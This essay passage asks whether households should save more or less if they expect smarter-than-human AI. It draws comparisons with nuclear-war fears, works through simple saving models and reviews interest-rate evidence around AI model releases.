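Saving more or less does little to protect a household from nuclear war, but citizens can try to prevent one. In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) attributed the general inaction to a feeling that one person can't make a difference. They added that people who feel this way may also fail to tell real threats from false ones, since the answer wouldn't change what they do. Fuld and Nevin therefore expected education about the danger to achieve little unless it also made people feel they could affect the outcome.

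In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film that shows an American city and its surroundings after a nuclear attack. Fiske reviewed the many studies of its effects and found that people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, whether or not they had watched, and their picture of the aftermath became bleaker. Their views on policy didn't change, nor did their sense that they could influence events. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information, but Congress and the White House didn't receive a large number of letters.

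Some campaigners drew the same lesson. *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that activists had numbed many people by frightening them and should appeal to more positive emotions.

Yet the early 1980s also brought some of the largest protests in American history. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to call for a nuclear freeze, and later that year voters backed a freeze in most of the states that put one on the ballot. One more marcher in a crowd of a million matters even less than one letter to Congress, so if people acted only when their own contribution could change the result, nobody would have marched.

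Fiske's portrait of the activists helps to explain why it wasn't. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, had family and friends who supported them, and believed that citizens working together could influence the government. They thought a nuclear war was preventable but not survivable. Survivalists, who stocked shelters and made evacuation plans, believed the reverse. Each group had found something to do that it thought would work, and most other people apparently hadn't. (As with the owners of flood boards, the belief may partly have followed the action.)

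So Fuld and Nevin were probably right that powerlessness held people back, if powerlessness includes doubt about what a group can achieve as well as doubt about oneself. That feeling can change. The historian Paul Boyer summed up the American response to nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980 in the title *From Activism to Apathy*, but the great marches came soon afterwards.

The million in New York were still less than half of one percent of the population. Fiske (1987) points out in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* that this is normal, because most people do little about any political issue beyond voting. Their inaction over nuclear war may therefore need no special explanation. The same could be true of the many Americans who tell pollsters they want a pause in AI development and then do nothing to bring one about.

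### How far the comparison with AI goes

Suppose a couple with an income of $50,000 save 9% of it instead of 10% because they suspect they may not live to old age. They would save $500 less a year. Their neighbours wouldn't notice, and the couple might not connect the change with the news. Expecting smarter-than-human machines could be having a similar effect now on people who would truthfully say they have no plan.

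The direction of the effect on saving is much less certain for AI than for nuclear war. A full-scale nuclear war would have killed most savers or left them with little to buy, and it offered no one a windfall. People who expect smarter-than-human machines can have reasons to save either more or less, so an average across the population might show no change.

People also knew what they were afraid of, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and the government had told them how thick a shelter wall should be. Missiles would have arrived within minutes or hours, but machines may take over some jobs years before others, which would give many workers time to notice and respond. Voters who wanted fewer warheads didn't have to give up anything they used themselves, while those who want AI development to stop may use a chatbot at work every day.

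The nuclear war people expected never came. Their fear may still have been reasonable, since a danger with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen. But a 35-year-old who ran down her savings in 1983 because she expected a war would have needed that money when she turned 65 in 2013.

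## Would a household that took the prospect seriously save more or less?

People who expect smarter-than-human machines have given each other opposite advice about money for at least fifteen years. Some say to invest as much as possible before other people catch on, and others say not to bother saving. A firm belief that the machines are coming can support either choice, because the right amount to save depends on what happens to wages afterwards and on whether money still buys anything.

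### Believers who disagree

Joshua Fox's *Planning for the End of the Era* (2011) traced the disagreement to three different ideas that people call the Singularity. Fox managed software development at IBM and was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superintelligence safe.

Someone who expects technology to keep accelerating, as Ray Kurzweil does, should buy shares across the whole market, because as machines replace workers, labour loses value and the machines' owners gain. But Kurzweil, who started a hedge fund, also expects the riches to reach everyone, which leaves little reason to save for a share of them. The economist James Miller, whom Fox cites, predicted that as the Singularity approached, people would spend freely instead of saving for retirement, and that interest rates would rise as a result.

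Someone who thinks nobody can predict what follows the Singularity has no reason to expect a brokerage account to be worth anything afterward. But that doesn't justify selling everything. Many followers of the preacher William Miller sold their possessions before October 22, 1844, when he expected the world to end, and Fox points out that if it had, the money would have been as useless to them as the possessions.

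Believers in an intelligence explosion also don't expect their pensions to matter, but they think people can influence the outcome. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's employees had no retirement savings plan and worked to improve the odds of a good outcome. An employee who was 30 then is 45 now and may still need a pension.

Longer lives would be a reason to save more. Fox suggested buying an annuity, a contract that pays an income until death, before insurers notice that people are about to live much longer. That works only if the insurer survives and the dollars it pays still buy something a century from now.

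The investor Peter Thiel looked for an investment that would do well at both extremes. At a 2007 conference he gave the example of insurance companies, which would make large profits if everything went well and which governments would have to rescue in a widespread disaster. If civilisation collapsed, no investment would matter. The rescue is the weak part of this argument, because a government can protect an insurer's customers and still leave its shareholders with almost nothing.

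Elon Musk gave simpler advice on a podcast in January 2026, saying of retirement saving that "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to make goods, education and medical care so plentiful that living standards will no longer depend on wages or savings. As the world's richest man, he loses nothing if he is wrong, but only 55% of American adults have enough set aside to cover three months' expenses.

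In her column *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) replies with several possible futures. AI might resemble railways or electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2% a year. Share prices would then rise, but not by enough to support people who hadn't saved. If AI did far more and cured cancer, people would have more years of retirement to pay for, and human carers would probably cost more. If it disappointed, markets would fall and the government would struggle to pay for benefits. She agrees with Musk only about the future in which AI kills everyone, which she considers too unlikely to guide anyone's saving. She doesn't consider a future in which most wages disappear but people still have to pay for goods.

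Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the future Schrager sets aside is the likely one. In *What does it do to your daily life*, they say they don't pay into 401(k)s, the usual American retirement accounts, but add that this isn't very informative because they could retire tomorrow on their other investments. Soares's career is better evidence of what he believes. He left the technology industry in 2014 to work on the problem for a third of his old salary.

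Critics ask why people who expect smarter-than-human machines to end the world don't take out huge thirty-year loans that they would never have to repay. They answer that no bank would lend to someone who planned to spend the money on campaigning or luxury and expected to die before repaying it, and that they won't lie to get a loan. The loan would also be a worse deal than the critics suppose, because repayments start at once. On a $300,000 loan at 6%, a borrower pays about $1,800 a month. If the world ended after ten years, she would already have paid about $216,000.

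### One household, two answers

The same 30% chance of a transition can lead a household to borrow or to save. In a simple example, a household earns 100 in this period and expects to earn 100 in the next, with each period lasting perhaps twenty years. It can save or borrow without interest. As in the earlier example of the woman who gains or loses $40,000, each doubling of spending improves life by the same amount. Economists call this logarithmic utility, in which spending *c* gives satisfaction ln *c*, so one extra unit of spending is worth 1/*c*.

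If the household saves *s*, it spends 100 − *s* now and 100 + *s* later. (A negative *s* means borrowing.) It does best when the last unit it spends is worth the same in both periods, which gives the first-order condition:

1/(100 − *s*) = 1/(100 + *s*)

The solution is *s* = 0, so a household that expects no transition saves nothing.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that money will be useless in the second period, because everyone is dead or because everything is free. Spending in that period then counts for only 70% as much:

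1/(100 − *s*) = 0.7/(100 + *s*)

100 + *s* = 70 − 0.7*s*

*s* = −30/1.7 ≈ −18

The household borrows about 18, so it spends 118 now and, if money still matters, 82 later. It borrows the same amount whether the prospect is ruin or abundance, although ruin is the worst possible outcome and abundance perhaps the best.

Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the household's wage will vanish while everything in the shops still has a price. In that case it will have only its savings to live on:

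1/(100 − *s*) = 0.7/(100 + *s*) + 0.3/*s*

Multiplying out gives *s*² + 15*s* − 1,500 = 0, whose positive solution is about 32, so the household saves nearly a third of its income.

That figure is too high for most people. Under logarithmic utility, having nothing to spend is infinitely bad, so the household will always save something, however small the chance of losing its wage. In a country with welfare, it might still receive 40 from the state after losing its wage. Replacing 0.3/*s* with 0.3/(40 + *s*) lowers its saving to about 14. The table also includes households that see some chance of both outcomes.

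| Chance that money is useless | Chance that the wage vanishes | With no public income | With a public income of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0% | Borrows 18 | Borrows 18 |
| 25% | 5% | Saves 10 | Borrows 8 |
| 15% | 15% | Saves 21 | Saves 3 |
| 0% | 30% | Saves 32 | Saves 14 |

A household that can count on the public income and fears both outcomes equally saves 3. That is almost what it would save if it had never heard of the transition, because it has one strong reason to save more and another to save less, and the two nearly cancel.

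The savings rule from the Effective Altruism Forum, which cuts saving in proportion to the chance of a transition, is fairly accurate under its own assumptions. With logarithmic utility and no interest, a worker who would normally save 10% of her pay, and who sees a 60% chance of no transition before she retires, should save about 6.25%, while the rule gives 6%. But even a modest chance of a long period without wages can mean that she should save more than she normally would.

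### A race to be rich in time

Savings might also determine how much of the new economy a household owns. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a transition in which AI takes over all human work and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth relative to other households' when the technology arrives.

A number called λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share. If it is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and if it is 4, the same household gets 46% more. Maresca assumes that productivity grows by 30% a year after the transition, and takes the probable dates from either the researcher Ajeya Cotra or Metaculus. The table gives the interest rates in the model's first year, before any transition.

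| Dates from | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Plentiful saving normally pushes interest rates down, but in this model saving and interest rates are both high. A household's later share depends only on the capital it owns, such as machines and buildings, and not on money it has lent. It will therefore lend only at an interest rate high enough to make up for the share it gives up. Every household in the model starts out equally rich and saves the same amount, so none gains a larger share and all have less to spend in the meantime.

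The model's households begin by saving about 80% of what the economy produces. Maresca calls this extreme, and real households save nowhere near that much. The workers in the Boston Fed's survey who feared losing their jobs to AI expected to save a smaller share of their pay. With λ at 0, the model's households instead spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich later.

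The race is also much less attractive to a household that starts out poor. With λ at 4, a household with a tenth of the average wealth would get a ten-thousandth of what an average household gets. Saving another $1,000 would hardly change that. It would do better to vote for a candidate who promised to share the proceeds more equally.

### What interest rates would do if investors expected it

Surveys can't easily show whether people act on what they say, but long-term interest rates might. If every household in the example wanted to borrow 18, there would be nobody to borrow from. Interest rates would have to rise until households no longer wanted to borrow, which happens when they must repay 1 for every 0.7 they borrow. That is 43% interest over the whole period, or about 1.8% a year if the period lasts twenty years.

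Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *ρ* is how much people discount the future, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for an AI boom, gives 31%. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, because people discount the future more if they may not live to see it. So expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise long-term real rates.

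Share prices are much harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits of a boom, and the winning company might not be publicly traded. Higher interest rates would also reduce today's value of future profits.

Some evidence supports each part of the argument. Chow and his co-authors compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts in up to 89 countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates tended to be about half a point higher. At that ratio, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add around 15 points to real rates. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so most of the movement in rates has other causes.

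People also respond to how long they expect to live. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had learned something definite about their own lives, which people can't learn from a forecast of AGI.

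The rule has exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer, people may save more as a precaution. If it brings wonderful new products, an extra dollar could be worth as much to a rich person in 2050 as to an ordinary person today, and people might even save more to buy those products. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes this second objection. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replied that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but haven't stopped it.

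*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) concluded from the low interest rates of the time that either advanced AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin noted that the thirty-year real rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still considered that far below what investors would demand if they believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

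The example gives a rough guide to how much a rate like that rules out. Suppose a bond pays out in thirty years, and money might be useless by then. The table shows how much extra interest a buyer would need each year to make up for that risk.

| Chance that money is useless within 30 years | Extra interest a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 8.0 points |

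A real rate of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with investors being 90% sure, but it is easily compatible with their seeing a 10% or even a 30% chance, since nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. Halperin likewise claims only that investors don't seem to expect 30% growth soon with much confidence, and he says that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

The five largest American technology firms are betting on a boom. They spent $380 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Yet their model predicts only a moderate rise in interest rates, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, partly because uncertainty about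 the boom makes people save heavily as a precaution.

### What happened when new models came out

Economists can look at whether interest rates move when investors learn something about AI, rather than whether rates are high. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this with the yields on US government bonds, the interest rates that buyers earn on them. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

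Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The argument from doom and abundance implies that yields should have risen.

To check whether this was luck, the two economists compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over fifteen trading days on either side of a release, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds they tested. Over thirty days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is much less convincing. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for AGI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and didn't reliably rise around the other 13.

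Under the standard theory, the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of doom or abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. It would be strange if impressive new models had convinced investors that the economy was going to stagnate. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

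One possible explanation is that people save more because they fear for their wages. The household with a 30% chance of living on the public income of 40 would accept a return of about −1.8% a year over the twenty years. If AI news frightens enough people like that, they will buy safe bonds and push yields down, even if the economy as a whole is about to boom. In a later model by Maresca along these lines, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Another possibility is that AI makes wealthy shareholders richer and they save most of the gains. Under either explanation, share prices should rise, but neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear pattern around the releases.

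The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron look at the borrower instead. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay in The Two Cents, they argue that good news about AI makes the US government more likely to repay its debts in full. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises, but spending on pensions and health care rises much less. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion. Treasury yields could therefore fall even as investors expected faster growth, because the debt would be safer.

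This requires investors to see the debt as risky, which they may well do. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, a rush to safety should have lowered the ten-year yield, but it rose by 0.68 points in eight trading days, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026). By the essay's own account, Congress might also give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

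Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this reading in the price of insurance against a US government default, which mostly didn't change around the time of the releases. Bondholders might fear inflation more than an outright default, but yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Still, the two economists say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

AI may not have caused the falls in yields. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

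AI releases don't explain the recent rise in interest rates either. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the long-run real rate, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. In August 2026 Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Why Are Treasury Yields Rising* (2026), but that alone doesn't show that investors had started to expect the transition.

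So yields may show that AI news matters to investors, but neither Andrews and Farboodi's results nor the rival reading can show how likely investors think the transition is, or whether they expect it to go well. This is because fear for wages, safer government debt and a smaller chance of extinction could all lower the same yield. Bond prices also reflect the views of people and institutions with a lot of money to lend, so they are almost no guide to what a couple with $4,000 in the bank thinks.

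### Steps that hold up under several outcomes

A household can't find the right forecast in the bond market, so it has to choose without one. The table shows what it would spend now and later under three of the choices from the example, assuming it receives a public income of 40 if the wage vanishes.

| What happens | Borrow 18 | Save nothing | Save 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 118, then 82 | 100, then 100 | 86, then 114 |
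| The wage vanishes | 118, then 22 | 100, then 40 | 86, then 54 |
| Money becomes useless | 118 | 100 | 86 |

If nothing changes, saving 14 unnecessarily is only as bad as spending 1% less in both periods. If money becomes useless, the saver has given up 14% of her spending in the only period when money was useful, a real but bearable loss. The borrower who loses her wage has to get by on 22, about half of what she would have had by doing nothing. Anyone who isn't nearly sure that money will stop mattering therefore has a good reason to keep saving.

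Where she keeps the savings matters more than it would for someone who expects an ordinary future. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar she pays into a pension, she should usually take the offer. Even with a 30% chance that the money becomes useless, each dollar she contributes is worth $1.05 on average before any investment growth. For savings beyond the matched amount, she might prefer an ordinary account. Withdrawals from American retirement accounts before 59½ generally incur a 10% penalty, and a 40-year-old who loses her profession to a machine will need the money long before then.

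She also has a better reason than most people to own shares in many companies. If machines take over her work, some of her lost wage will go to their owners, and a low-fee index fund would make her a small part-owner. Shares are only a partial hedge, for the same reasons that their prices are hard to interpret, so she also needs some cash. Long-term bonds with fixed payments are riskier than they look if Chow and his co-authors are right about interest rates. A rise of one percentage point cuts the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about a quarter.

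A wider range of possible futures makes hard-to-reverse commitments less attractive, such as an annuity that can't be cashed in, a mortgage that takes two full salaries to pay, or eight years of training for one narrow job. A couple who could borrow $500,000 for a house might borrow $300,000, so that they could keep the house on one wage. They needn't avoid debt altogether, because a fixed-rate mortgage becomes a bargain if interest rates rise, as long as they can still make the payments.

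Skills are harder to choose. Musk expects office jobs to go first, and Schrager expects higher pay for work such as caring, which people may still want from other people. An accountant who is also good with clients, or who could run a small care business, has something to fall back on if machines take over the bookkeeping. But robots may take over other work sooner than Musk or Schrager expects, so an evening course like the office worker's is still safer than leaving a job to retrain.

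Most of this is what a sensible financial adviser would have told the same household in 1995. The difference is mainly one of degree. The household would keep more of its money easy to withdraw, take on less debt that only one career could repay, and rely less on any qualification staying useful for forty years. The advice changes more for things that money can't buy later, such as time with young children. A father who sees a 30% chance that his savings will be useless in twenty years has an extra reason to take three months of unpaid leave while his children are small, and to make up the pension payments afterwards.
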